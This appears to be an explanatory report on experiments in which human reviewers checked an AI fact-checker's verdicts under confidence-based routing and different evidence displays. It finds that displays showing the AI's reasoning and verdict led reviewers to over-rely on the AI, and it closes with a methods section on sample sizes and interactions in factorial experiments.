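The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long surpassed. The researchers trained it to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, select quotations, explain whether each claim was accurate, and then give a verdict. For a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, it might quote one page for the amount adults need (40 mg a day) and another for the amount in 100 grams of strawberries (58.8 mg). It would then explain that strawberries are a good source and label the sentence accurate.

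To get a confidence score, Jain and colleagues ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with the wrong format, which left about 33. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs with that verdict became its confidence. If 20 of 33 runs return "accurate", the AI's answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the score can't fall below 0.5.

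Reviewers saw the output of only one run. The researchers took the runs that had reached the majority verdict and showed the one that a separate model, trained on human preferences, scored highest. In the example, a reviewer would read the highest-scoring of the 20 arguments for "accurate" and none of the 13 against it. The only sign that the runs had disagreed would be the confidence score, if the display included it.

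### Sending the uncertain cases to people

The AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In the first round, people without AI help were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% of the time when the researchers took the majority of about five answers. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but not on the sentences where its confidence was low.

Jain and colleagues used this in a routing rule. When the AI's confidence was above 0.62, they accepted its verdict, and otherwise they used the majority answer from people. The top row of this table follows from the published totals:

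| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

The gain from routing is the share of cases sent to people multiplied by their accuracy lead over the AI on those cases. Here, the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 percentage points, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. This improvement is statistically significant (p = .012) and counts as complementary performance.

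Routing also limits how many errors any display can help reviewers catch. The AI made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above 0.62. Nobody reviews those sentences, so even a perfect display would leave more than half of the AI's errors in place.

The researchers chose 0.62 because it gave the highest accuracy on these same sentences, which makes the rule look somewhat better than it would on new ones. They acknowledge this, and a range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

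Confidence-based routing has done worse on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, it raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which items those were. On three deception-detection tests, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

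*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied a case with more room for improvement. On 3,957 items, groups of unaided people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%, but the two often made mistakes on different items. A router that always picked the right answer when either side had it would have scored 78.0%. The routers that the researchers tested scored on average 0.3 points lower than the better side alone, even though the researchers picked the best routing policy for each set-up after seeing the test results.

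A well-calibrated score can still be useless for routing. A checker that is right on 88% of sentences and always reports 88% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help decide which sentences to send to a person. Routing needs a score that is lower when the AI is wrong and people who are better than the AI on the low-scoring cases, and Jain and colleagues had both.

### The ten displays

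In the second round, a separate group of people used each display. The researchers built the displays from five parts:

- search results: the checker's queries, with links and short extracts from the pages
- evidence: the quotations that the checker selected from those extracts
- reasoning: the claims in the sentence, with an explanation of whether each is accurate
- verdict: "accurate" or "inaccurate", with a warning that it could be wrong
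- confidence: a level and a rounded percentage, such as "low (65%)"

Every version that showed evidence also showed the search results, and every version that showed reasoning also showed the evidence. The debate display showed two complete outputs side by side, without confidence scores. One argued that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. All participants, including those without AI help, could also search the web.

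The results below cover the 280 sentences that the routing rule sends to people. Figures with a decimal are published, and the others follow approximately from the published regression coefficients:

| Display | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 61.4% |
| Search results | 68.7% | 61–65% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 61–65% |
| Verdict | 69–71% | 53–57% |
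| Verdict and confidence | 68% | 53% |
| Evidence and reasoning | 69–71% | 53–57% |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | 69–71% | 53–57% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 42% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 69–71% | 46% |
| Debate | 64.9% | 58% |

The 67.3% for people without help is lower than the 71.3% in the routing table partly because it is an average of individual answers, not the result of a majority vote. A figure caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but the text repeatedly gives 67.3%, which also fits the regression better.

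Accuracy was significantly higher than with no help only when the display showed search results with evidence (p = .023). This result alone is modest support, because with nine comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value this low could be almost one in five. Overall accuracy with the evidence display also did not differ significantly from accuracy with most of the other displays, including the fullest one.

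The case for showing evidence is much stronger when the results are split by whether the AI was right. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were ready, Bridgers (2024) explained that the team was varying how much of the checker's output people saw because some displays might be more "leading" than others.

The two displays with reasoning and a verdict were the most leading. They raised people's accuracy from about 71% without help to roughly 84% to 88% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 61% to the mid-40s when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on only three in five of these sentences, so the losses nearly cancelled the gains.

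People who saw search results and evidence were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right, less often than people who saw its verdict. When the AI was wrong, they did no worse than unaided people, and they were right about 20 percentage points more often than people who also saw reasoning and a verdict, a difference of more than four standard errors. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues, whose participants caught more of a language model's errors with sources alone than with sources and an explanation.

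Every display made people slower than they were without help, and the evidence display was among the slower ones. Jain and colleagues suggest that people who saw evidence may have visited the linked pages more often. If so, the evidence helped by giving them better material to check, and checking takes longer per sentence than accepting a verdict.

The debate display caused no significant over-reliance, but people also relied on the AI less when it was right. Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they showed explanations for both sides of a claim. Jain and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from their debate result, because they had not trained the checker to argue both sides and the display had twice as much text as the next longest one.

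### Is a verdict harmless on its own?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a reviewer who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues' results seem to show when this happens. When the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse than without help if they saw its verdict with reasoning, a confidence score, or both, but not if they saw only the verdict. Jain and colleagues conclude that people tend to over-rely on a verdict when it comes with additional information.

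They define over-reliance as a loss of accuracy, compared with unaided people, on the sentences the AI got wrong, so mistakes that people would have made anyway don't count.

The paper's conclusion about confidence scores goes beyond its data. Adding the verdict and confidence lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.356 (p = .042). For the verdict alone, the paper gives only a range that covers three estimates, from a loss of 0.172 to a loss of 0.343, all with p-values above .054. If the verdict's estimate is near 0.343, the two displays had practically the same effect, and their p-values merely fell on either side of .05. Even if it is 0.172, the effects differ by only 0.18, or about one standard error.

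*The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) is about this mistake, which can also occur when p-values are far from the threshold. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of .005, which most people consider strong evidence, with one of .2, which most people would ignore. These correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is 1.4 times that of either estimate. The difference of 1.5 is then about 1.1 of these larger standard errors, so it is not statistically significant.

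The same check supports the conclusion that people probably over-relied more on a verdict that came with reasoning than on a verdict alone. With evidence, reasoning and a verdict, the loss was 0.768, which is 0.43 to 0.60 higher than with the verdict alone, or roughly 2.4 to 3.4 standard errors.

Adding a confidence score to that display reduced the loss from 0.768 to 0.636, a small difference in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore found no consistent evidence that confidence scores increase over-reliance.

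The confidence scores also had little chance to help, because the routing rule had already used them to pick these 280 sentences, so every score was between 50% and 62%. Reviewers can't use scores this similar to tell which verdicts to doubt. The low scores could still have made people more cautious about every verdict, but people who saw both the verdict and its score did not catch more errors than people who saw only the verdict.

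### What the subsets can't separate

The ten displays look close to a factorial design, and four of them allow a rough estimate of the interaction between the verdict and the evidence with reasoning. These four show no help, the verdict alone, evidence with reasoning, and all three together. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the interaction is between −0.08 and −0.42 in log-odds, depending on where the unpublished estimates lie in their range, with a standard error of about 0.25. The combination may have done more harm than the sum of the separate losses, but simple addition also fits the data.

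Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because the reasoning and the verdict overlap. Readers can infer the AI's verdict from reasoning that describes several sources as confirming a claim, even when the label is hidden. The combined display also included a separate verdict for each claim, which neither display had alone. The combined displays in the quizbowl and bird experiments also contained something new, which made their results hard to interpret for the same reason.

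Reasoning, evidence and search results were also bundled. Nobody saw evidence and a verdict without reasoning, although that is an obvious display to try given how well the evidence worked. With that display, accuracy might stay high because people check the verdict against the quotations, or fall because they stop reading once they know the answer. The experiment can't show which, and separating the effects of the parts would require varying each one independently.

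All ten displays used the same 280 sentences, and the AI was wrong on only about 110 of them. Using the same sentences makes comparisons between displays fair, but the regressions for this round accounted for differences between people, not between sentences. It is therefore less certain that the results would hold for a new set of sentences than the p-values suggest.

Shi and colleagues found a similar loss with a display that hid the AI's preferred answer. Their reviewers saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale but no confidence score. On items the AI got wrong, groups of reviewers were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% without help. When the AI's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, reviewers who picked a candidate rarely picked the right one, doing so only 11% of the time on a lie-detection test. Removing the label "verdict"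 may therefore not be enough if the arguments remain, though Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't identify the causal effect of the help.

### Paying for accuracy

People might defer to a persuasive display because they have little reason to check it. Jain and colleagues tested this by repeating three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their answers right.

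On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided people's accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = .049). People who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict were only about 40% accurate on those sentences with the bonus, so the display lowered accuracy at least as much as it did without one. Neither the bonus nor the warnings on the screen and in the tutorial prevented over-reliance.

Without the bonus, people were 6.0 points more accurate with the evidence display than with no help. With the bonus, the gain was 3.5 points and not significant. The two effects differ by less than one standard error, so this is another case where a significant result and a nonsignificant one could easily differ by chance. Jain and colleagues nevertheless write that incentives decreased the positive effect of assistance.

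### From 89.3% to 91.3%

Jain and colleagues then combined routing with the best display, which showed search results and evidence. They collected more answers from people using this display and took the majority answer for each of the 280 uncertain sentences. Individual answers were right 75.1% of the time and majority answers 84.5%. Using the majority answers raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, significantly above the 89.3% from routing with unaided people (p = .001).

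The evidence was not the only difference between these two figures. The 91.3% came from an experiment that was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the reviewers had practice. It also had more answers per sentence, which makes a majority vote more reliable. A later round compared unaided and assisted people under equal conditions:

| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Average answers per sentence | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
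|---|---|---|
| Nobody (AI alone) | – | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, first round | 5.3 | 89.3% |
| People with evidence, extra experiment | 6.4 | 91.3% |
| Unaided people, later round | 3.6 | 90.3% |
| People with evidence, later round | 3.6 | 90.5% |
| People with evidence, reasoning and verdict, later round | 3.6 | 89.3% |
| People with all of this and confidence, later round | 3.6 | 88.9% |

91.3% is a fair measure of what the whole arrangement achieved, but most of the 2-point improvement over 89.3% probably came from practice and extra votes. In the later round, unaided people achieved half of that improvement with fewer answers per sentence, and evidence added only another 0.2 points.

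### When reviewers get better

The later round was open to the whole pool, including people who had done this task or similar ones for other teams. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided people were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%. Showing evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004).

One likely reason is that deferring to the AI had become more harmful. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences. A person of average skill who always followed it would have lost 6.8 points in the second round and 13.6 in the later one. The display could therefore do more harm without becoming more persuasive, because the judgement it replaced was more accurate.

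Practised reviewers may also need the evidence less because they can find it themselves. Everyone could search the web, and people who have checked many sentences have probably learned which searches work. The quotations would then mostly repeat what these reviewers would have found anyway, just as the apprentices in Kalyuga and colleagues' study heard the same text they read.

The change in the effect of the full display is better established than the change in the effect of evidence. The effect of evidence on the log-odds of a correct answer fell from 0.31 to about 0.11, only around one standard error, so evidence may still help practised people a little. The effect of the full display went from slightly positive to −0.32, a change of more than two standard errors. Both comparisons are rough because the regressions in the two rounds differed somewhat.

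Practice may not explain all of this. People chose whether to come back, and those who did may have been better at the task from the start. The later round also covered all 1,918 sentences, while the second round covered only those with a confidence of 0.75 or less. People in the later round therefore saw an assistant that was right about 88% of the time, and seeing it do well on easy sentences may have led them to trust it more on hard ones. A display that is safe when people see only uncertain cases could be less safe when they see all cases.

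Jain and colleagues expected the fuller displays to do better with a higher threshold, because people would then review more cases where the AI was right. They also considered using different displays at different levels of confidence, such as evidence for the least certain sentences and the full display for the next group. Neither approach worked better than routing with the evidence display. The best threshold never exceeded 0.75, and when the AI's confidence was above that, it was better to let the AI decide alone.

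Without routing, even people with AI help were less accurate than the checker alone. Jain and colleagues therefore describe complementarity as a moving target that depends on the skill of both the AI and its reviewers. A display that passes a test with new reviewers would need retesting once they gain experience and again when the model changes.

Such tests require cases with known answers. Jain and colleagues chose single sentences over whole chatbot responses because trained fact-checkers could label single sentences reliably. They expect reliable labeling to become harder as AI improves, because experts may eventually be unable to tell whether the AI or their own label is wrong.

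## How to detect an interaction in an experiment

Jain and colleagues compared ten displays on the same sentences but could not separate the effects of the verdict, the reasoning and the evidence. Testing many displays helps only if they include the right combinations and people make enough decisions with each. The smallest design that can measure an interaction has two aids and four displays: neither aid, the first alone, the second alone, and both together.

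### A design for two aids

Suppose the newspaper wants to know whether its editors should see a confidence score, source evidence or both. Every display contains the claim and the AI's verdict. One random draw decides whether to add the score, and another decides whether to add a passage from a relevant document, such as the line in the transit authority's report. The outcome is 1 if the editor decides correctly and 0 otherwise. The following regression describes the results:

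correct = b₀ + b₁S + b₂E + b₃(S × E) + error

S is 1 when the display includes the score and 0 when it doesn't, and E works the same way for the evidence. The product S × E is therefore 1 only when the editor sees both.

| Display | Terms that apply | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | b₀ | 70% |
| Verdict and score | b₀ + b₁ | 74% |
| Verdict and evidence | b₀ + b₂ | 78% |
| Verdict, score and evidence | b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ | 77% |

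Here b₁ is +4 points, b₂ is +8 and b₃, the interaction, is −5.

The coefficient b₁ is the effect of the score without evidence, not its overall effect. With evidence, the effect of the score is b₁ + b₃, or −1 point, and the average of the two effects is +1.5. A commenter on the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes a hospital study in which the researchers mistook this kind of coefficient for an overall effect. The coefficient for safety leadership was about +1 and its interaction with hospital size about −1, so leadership made a difference only in small hospitals. The researchers concluded that it mattered in general and mattered more in small ones. Coding each variable as −0.5 and +0.5 instead of 0 and 1 avoids the problem, because b₁ is then the average effect.

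The newspaper also needs to know whether the interaction changes when the AI is wrong. This takes another variable, W, which is 1 for wrong verdicts, and four more terms:

b₄W + b₅(S × W) + b₆(E × W) + b₇(S × E × W)

With the original 0/1 coding, the interaction is b₃ when the AI is right and b₃ + b₇ when it is wrong. Expertise can be added in the same way, as a variable X and its products with the others. Including every product of S, E, W and X gives 16 terms, and few experiments have enough data to estimate them all. Researchers do not assign expertise at random, so a difference between experts and novices may come from something else, such as age or practice with the software.

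Some editors are better than others and some claims are harder, so the model should also include a random effect for each editor and each claim. These terms treat the editors and claims in the experiment as samples from larger groups. The model should let the effects of the aids vary across editors and claims too, since a passage may settle one claim and confuse editors about another. Without the claim terms, a result that depends on a few unusual claims can look as if it would hold for any claim.

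### Why interactions need so many decisions

Let σ be the standard deviation of a single decision and n the number of decisions per display. If the decisions are independent, each display's average has a variance of σ²/n. The interaction is the sum of two of these averages minus the sum of the other two. The variances of independent averages add even when the averages are subtracted, so the interaction has a variance of 4σ²/n and a standard error of 2σ/√n.

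The average effect of the score uses the same four numbers but halves the result:

[Y(score) + Y(both)]/2 − [Y(neither) + Y(evidence)]/2

Halving an estimate halves its standard error, so the average effect, also called the main effect, has a standard error of σ/√n here. The interaction is not halved, so its standard error is twice as large.

To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. At 70% accuracy, the variance of a single decision, σ², is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With n decisions per display, the standard error of the interaction is 2σ/√n. A 5-point interaction therefore requires 0.05 = 2.8 × 2σ/√n, which gives about 2,600 decisions per display, or 10,500 across the four displays. A 5-point main effect requires about 660 per display.

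Interactions are often smaller than main effects, which makes them even harder to detect. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, the experiment needs 16 times as many decisions to detect it as reliably. With 660 decisions per display, a 2.5-point interaction would be significant only about 10% of the time, and the significant estimates would average around 8.6 points, more than three times the true value. When a small experiment reports a large interaction, chance may therefore have inflated the estimate.

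Kim and colleagues' preregistered three-factor study has a standard error of about 5 points for the interaction, so it would detect a true 5-point interaction about 17% of the time.

The research methods blog Data Colada starts from a study with 50 people in each of two groups. Showing that a second factor removes the effect takes at least 400 people in total, and detecting a three-way interaction takes at least 1,600. If the second factor removes only 70% of the effect, each group needs 200 people instead of 100. With only 50 people per group, power would fall from 80% to 51% even if the second factor removed the effect completely.

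Oversight experiments are harder still, because researchers care most about the decisions where the AI is wrong. If it is wrong on 20% of claims, they have to collect 13,000 decisions per display to get 2,600 on wrong verdicts. They can raise the share of wrong verdicts, but editors who keep seeing mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

### When one person answers many times

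Two answers from the same editor provide less information than answers from two editors, because a skilled editor tends to get both right. If each person uses only one display and makes m decisions, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. With 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The experiment then needs about 7,600 decisions per display, from 382 people per display or roughly 1,530 in total.

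Letting every editor use all four displays greatly reduces this number, because an editor's general skill raises accuracy with every display and so cancels out of the comparison. The factor becomes 1 − ρ, or 0.9, so 119 people who make 20 decisions with each display would be enough.

That calculation assumes that the aids interact the same way for everyone. If the interaction varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, those 119 people give about 60% power instead of 80%. Asking each of them for more answers wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes from which people took part.

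The number of items also limits precision. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 15 points across claims, an experiment with 20 claims has a standard error of at least 3.4 points (15/√20), however many people take part. Casolin and colleagues used 12 bird photographs, and the AI was wrong on only five.

### Setting the sample size by simulation

No simple formula covers all these sources of variation at once, but a computer can run the planned experiment thousands of times on invented data. *On Calculating Power for Interactions in 2 x 2 Factorial Designs* describes a basic version that starts from the four averages a researcher expects. For the editors, the steps would be:

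1. Choose the expected accuracy for each display, separately for right and wrong verdicts.
2. Choose how much people and claims differ, both in overall accuracy and in their response to the aids. A pilot study can suggest values.
3. Generate a full set of right and wrong decisions for, say, 120 editors and 80 claims.
4. Fit the planned regression and record whether the interaction is significant.
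5. Repeat many times, then try other numbers of editors and claims.

The power is the share of simulated experiments that give a significant result. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from the MRC CBU research unit in Cambridge, provides code for this kind of simulation and lets the user set the number of participants. Its example runs 100 experiments at a time. At 80% power, the resulting estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which 1,000 runs would reduce to about 1.3.

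The values assumed in a simulation matter more than the number of runs. Researchers will plan for too few claims if the simulation leaves out differences between claims, and too few people if it assumes an interaction as large as one found in a small earlier study.

### Points, percentages and log-odds

An interaction can also appear or disappear depending on how one measures accuracy. When medical students received wrong AI advice, explanations lowered their accuracy from 10.4% to 7.3% with a single recommendation and from 18.2% to 11.6% with probabilities. The table compares these losses on three scales:

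| Measure of the loss | Single recommendation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −3.1 | −6.6 |
| Relative to the starting value | −30% | −36% |
| Log-odds | −0.39 | −0.53 |

In percentage points, explanations reduced accuracy more than twice as much for students with probabilities as for those without. The losses are much closer on the other two scales because students with probabilities had higher accuracy before explanations were added. If explanations had lowered their log-odds by 0.39, as they did for students without probabilities, their accuracy would have fallen by 5.1 points. About 2 of the 3.5 extra points of harm could therefore come from the higher baseline alone. Based on the published standard errors, the interaction is 1.1 standard errors from zero in points, but only about 0.4 in log-odds.

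Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre drive, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h, but only 14 minutes when going from 60 to 70.

Logistic regression has the same property. Suppose two aids each add 0.5 to the log-odds of a correct answer and have no interaction on that scale. If accuracy starts at 70%, either aid alone raises it to 79.4% and both together raise it to 86.4%, which is an interaction of −2.4 percentage points. A product term of zero in a logistic regression therefore doesn't mean that the gains add up in percentage points.

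Which scale is right depends on the question. Percentage points suit a newspaper that wants fewer mistakes in print, since each point is one more correct decision in a hundred. A claim about how people think needs more care. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that response probabilities are of interest only as reflections of something underlying, such as the strength of a memory, and that researchers must specify how the two are related. Khanna and colleagues make such a claim when they suggest that explanations turn an uncertain signal into a convincing story. A difference of 3.5 points doesn't support it unless a point represents the same amount of persuasion at 10% accuracy as at 18%.

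### Interactions that no change of scale can remove

A change of scale can stretch or shrink differences, but it can't reverse the order of the results. So if an aid helps in one condition and harms in another, no change of scale can remove the interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues call these interactions nonremovable. If each aid changes accuracy in the same direction whether or not the other is present, some change of scale can make the effects add up exactly, and the interaction is removable.

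In the invented examples with 20 errors at the start of this report, the crowded display has a nonremovable interaction, because aid B raises the number of errors caught from 0 to 10 when used alone but lowers it from 10 to 7 when added to A. The interaction between overlapping aids is removable, because B helps in both cases, raising the number from 0 to 10 alone and from 10 to 12 when added to A. These effects add up on a scale that counts the last two errors as much as the first ten, perhaps because the last two are so hard to find.

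The medical students' results include one interaction that a change of scale can remove and one that it cannot. When the AI's advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy in both formats, and probabilities raised it with and without explanations, so the interaction between explanations and probabilities is removable. The interaction between explanations and the correctness of the advice is not removable, because explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong.

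When one aid has no effect at all in one condition, Wagenmakers and colleagues call the interaction "borderline nonremovable", because it is so difficult to prove that an effect is exactly zero. A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the effect is zero, especially when the task is so easy or so hard that accuracy could hardly change.

Researchers often overlook these distinctions. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, partly by eye, and found that only four were nonremovable. They also gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four recognised a removable interaction.

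Garcia Marques et al. (2014) draw the same distinction between interpretable and uninterpretable interactions. To count as interpretable, an interaction must be more than twice as large as the average effect of the score, because only then does the score have opposite effects with and without evidence. The score's effect equals its average effect minus half the interaction when there is no evidence, and plus half the interaction when there is. In the editors' example, the interaction is −5 points, so the score's effect is 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 points without evidence and 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 point with it.

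Although the interaction's standard error is twice that of the score's average effect, an interaction of this size is easier to detect than the average effect. Showing that the score does harm alongside evidence is harder, because detecting a 1-point loss with 80% power would take about 33,000 independent decisions per display.

### Testing more than two aids

With five aids that can each be on or off, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible displays and ten pairs of aids. Researchers can choose among several designs:

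| Design | Displays | Pairwise interactions it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 32 | All ten, as well as interactions among three or more aids |
| Half-fraction | 16 | All ten, if interactions among three or more aids are negligible |
| Adding one aid at a time | 6 | None |
| Each aid alone, plus a display without aids | 6 | None |

Adding aids to a factorial design requires many more displays but not necessarily many more decisions, because every decision helps to estimate every effect. The 10,500 independent decisions that could detect a 5-point interaction between two aids could also be used to test five aids, with about 330 decisions for each of the 32 displays. Each pair's interaction is then an average over displays with and without the other three aids.

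The *IMPROVE-2* trial tested seven components of a depression treatment. It needed 632 people to detect a small effect of one component, according to *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*. The factorial design could use the same people for all seven components, whereas seven separate experiments of that size would need over 4,400. An interaction would have to be twice as large as the effect of a single component to be as easy to detect with 632 people.

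*Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) likewise finds that factorial designs are generally more economical than separate experiments. It recommends weighing the cost of recruiting people against the cost of creating more conditions. Switching a panel on or off in an AI display is usually cheap, so recruiting qualified reviewers will likely cost more.

A half-fraction uses 16 displays, chosen to keep every aid and every pair balanced. One such set contains all displays with one, three or five aids. Researchers can use it to estimate all ten pairwise interactions, even though no display has exactly two aids. However, they cannot separate each pairwise interaction from the interaction among the other three aids, a problem called aliasing. If confidence scores and highlights seem to interact, the cause could be a joint effect of retrieved examples, source evidence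 and written explanations.

*Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)* (Gwadz, Collins and colleagues, 2017) describes a planned trial of this kind for people with HIV who were not taking medication. The trial would test five components, including counselling, support groups and peer mentoring, by assigning 512 people to 16 of the 32 possible combinations. Each combination would have only 32 people, but each component's main effect would be estimated by comparing 256 people who receive one version with 256 who receive the other.

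Ignoring interactions among three or more aids is riskier for displays, because overload may begin only when a screen is nearly full. Suppose accuracy is 70% with every display except the one with all five aids, where it drops to 54%. The half-fraction would then show an interaction of −4 points for each of the ten pairs, although no pair does any harm by itself. It also can't test the assumption that the larger interactions are negligible, because all 16 of its averages are used to estimate the baseline, five main effects and ten pairwise interactions. The full factorial would show that the harm is confined to one display.

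Adding aids one at a time is the most natural design for a product team, but it can't show whether the aids interact. Suppose accuracy is 70% without aids, 74% with a score, and 77% with the score and evidence. Evidence added 3 points to a display that already had the score. If evidence alone would also add 3 points, the interaction is zero, but if it would add 8, the interaction is −5 points. Measuring the interaction requires testing a display with evidence and no score. The stepwise result is still useful to a team that will show the score anyway.

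Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, built up a display for checking legal claims against confidentiality agreements. The participants had degrees in administration or law and worked in legal functions:

| Display | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Option to see the AI's answer and confidence | 76.0% | 28.1% |
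| Plus a role, a work record and an "I don't know" option | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Plus feedback after each decision | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| Plus highlights on the contract | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Highlighted training examples instead | 86.3% | 15.4% |

Highlights seem to have made people miss more of the AI's errors, but they always came with feedback and access to the AI's confidence. People in the last two groups also answered again after seeing the explanation, so the change could partly reflect the second chance. The numbers are also small. The five displays produced 1,108 answers in total, and the percentages before and after the highlights exactly match 7 correct out of 26 and 4 out of 27. The training examples always had highlights, so we can't tell from this experiment what plain examples would have done.

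### Showing that a second aid adds nothing

Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether any benefit from a second aid is too small to matter. They first choose the smallest benefit that would matter, say 3 points, and then test whether the data rule out a benefit that large. This is a stricter standard than the common practice of concluding that the aid adds no benefit because its effect was not significant.

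Suppose adding evidence to the score changes accuracy by +0.5 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The 90% interval runs from −2.0 to just under +3.0, so a benefit of 3 points is unlikely. With a standard error of 4, the interval would run from −6 to +7, which is too wide to rule out a benefit of that size. A 90% interval is the convention here because each end serves as a separate test at the 5% level. To claim that adding evidence makes no difference in either direction, the researchers must also rule out a loss of 3 points.

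If the true benefit is zero and accuracy is 70%, an experiment needs about 2,900 independent decisions per display to rule out a gain of 3 percentage points with 80% power. Few experiments so far could have done this, although Bansal and colleagues' data on highlights do rule out a gain that large for the beer reviews they used.

A test of whether combining two aids adds any benefit should compare the display with both aids to the display with the better single aid. Testing for an interaction also requires the display with the other aid alone and the display with neither.

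Bayesian methods offer another way to weigh evidence for no effect. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* also recommends breaking a complicated interaction into specific questions. Its example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word and respond more slowly if the word names a different colour. In the invented data, a hypnotic suggestion that the words are meaningless reduces this delay from 100 to 40 milliseconds but doesn't change the 30-millisecond advantage when the word and colour match. One overall test would mix the two results. An experiment on displays with no score, a percentage or a verbal confidence level could likewise test separately whether showing evidence changes the effect of having a score and the effect of giving it as a percentage rather than in words.

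### Keeping the comparison fair

The combined display should contain exactly what the single-aid displays contain, but in the quizbowl, bird and Wikipedia experiments it did not. Designers who want to highlight the evidence, for example, can test the highlighting as another aid. The verdict should also appear in all displays or in none.

Layout can also create an interaction. If adding the evidence pushes the score off the screen, the full display will do worse for a reason that has little to do with the aids themselves. Keeping each aid in a fixed position prevents this. Filling an empty panel with irrelevant text of the same length would help to separate the effort of reading from the value of the content. The random highlights in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed served a similar purpose.

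When each editor uses all four displays, the order has to vary. Four orders are enough for every display to appear once in each position and to follow every other display exactly once:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | Score | Both | Evidence |
| 2 | Score | Evidence | Neither | Both |
| 3 | Evidence | Both | Score | Neither |
| 4 | Both | Neither | Evidence | Score |

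With equal numbers of editors in each order, practice and tiredness affect all displays about equally. But if the evidence shows editors that the AI often makes mistakes, they may distrust its scores later. Balancing the order spreads such effects across displays without removing them. Comparing just the first display each editor used is a useful check, though it uses only a quarter of the data.

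Preregistration matters especially for interactions because there are so many to choose from. Five aids form ten pairs, and even if no pair interacts, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* describes interactions as an "escape valve" for researchers whose main effect fails to appear. A plan for the editors' experiment should specify the interaction of interest, its scale, and the smallest effect that would matter. It should also specify whether the main test uses all verdicts or only the wrong ones.

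### How much information each aid adds

Even a precisely estimated interaction doesn't show whether two aids provide the same information or whether people use them badly. Researchers can investigate this by calculating how well an ideal reasoner could do with the same information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines an aid's value as the improvement such a reasoner could gain from it beyond what people's decisions already reveal. One version averages over all cases, and another is used to find individual cases where people could have made better use of information such as a particular AI prediction.

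Suppose the newspaper records the editors' decisions with the verdict only, and then calculates how many decisions an ideal reasoner could get right by combining them with each aid:

| Information added | Ideal reasoner | Editors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Score | 76% | 74% |
| Evidence | 85% | 78% |
| Both | 90% | 77% |
| Interaction (points) | −1 | −5 |

The two aids overlap very little in content, since the evidence could add 14 points even after the score, but the editors gained only 3. Removing duplicated information would therefore not help much, and the newspaper should look at how editors read and weigh the two aids.

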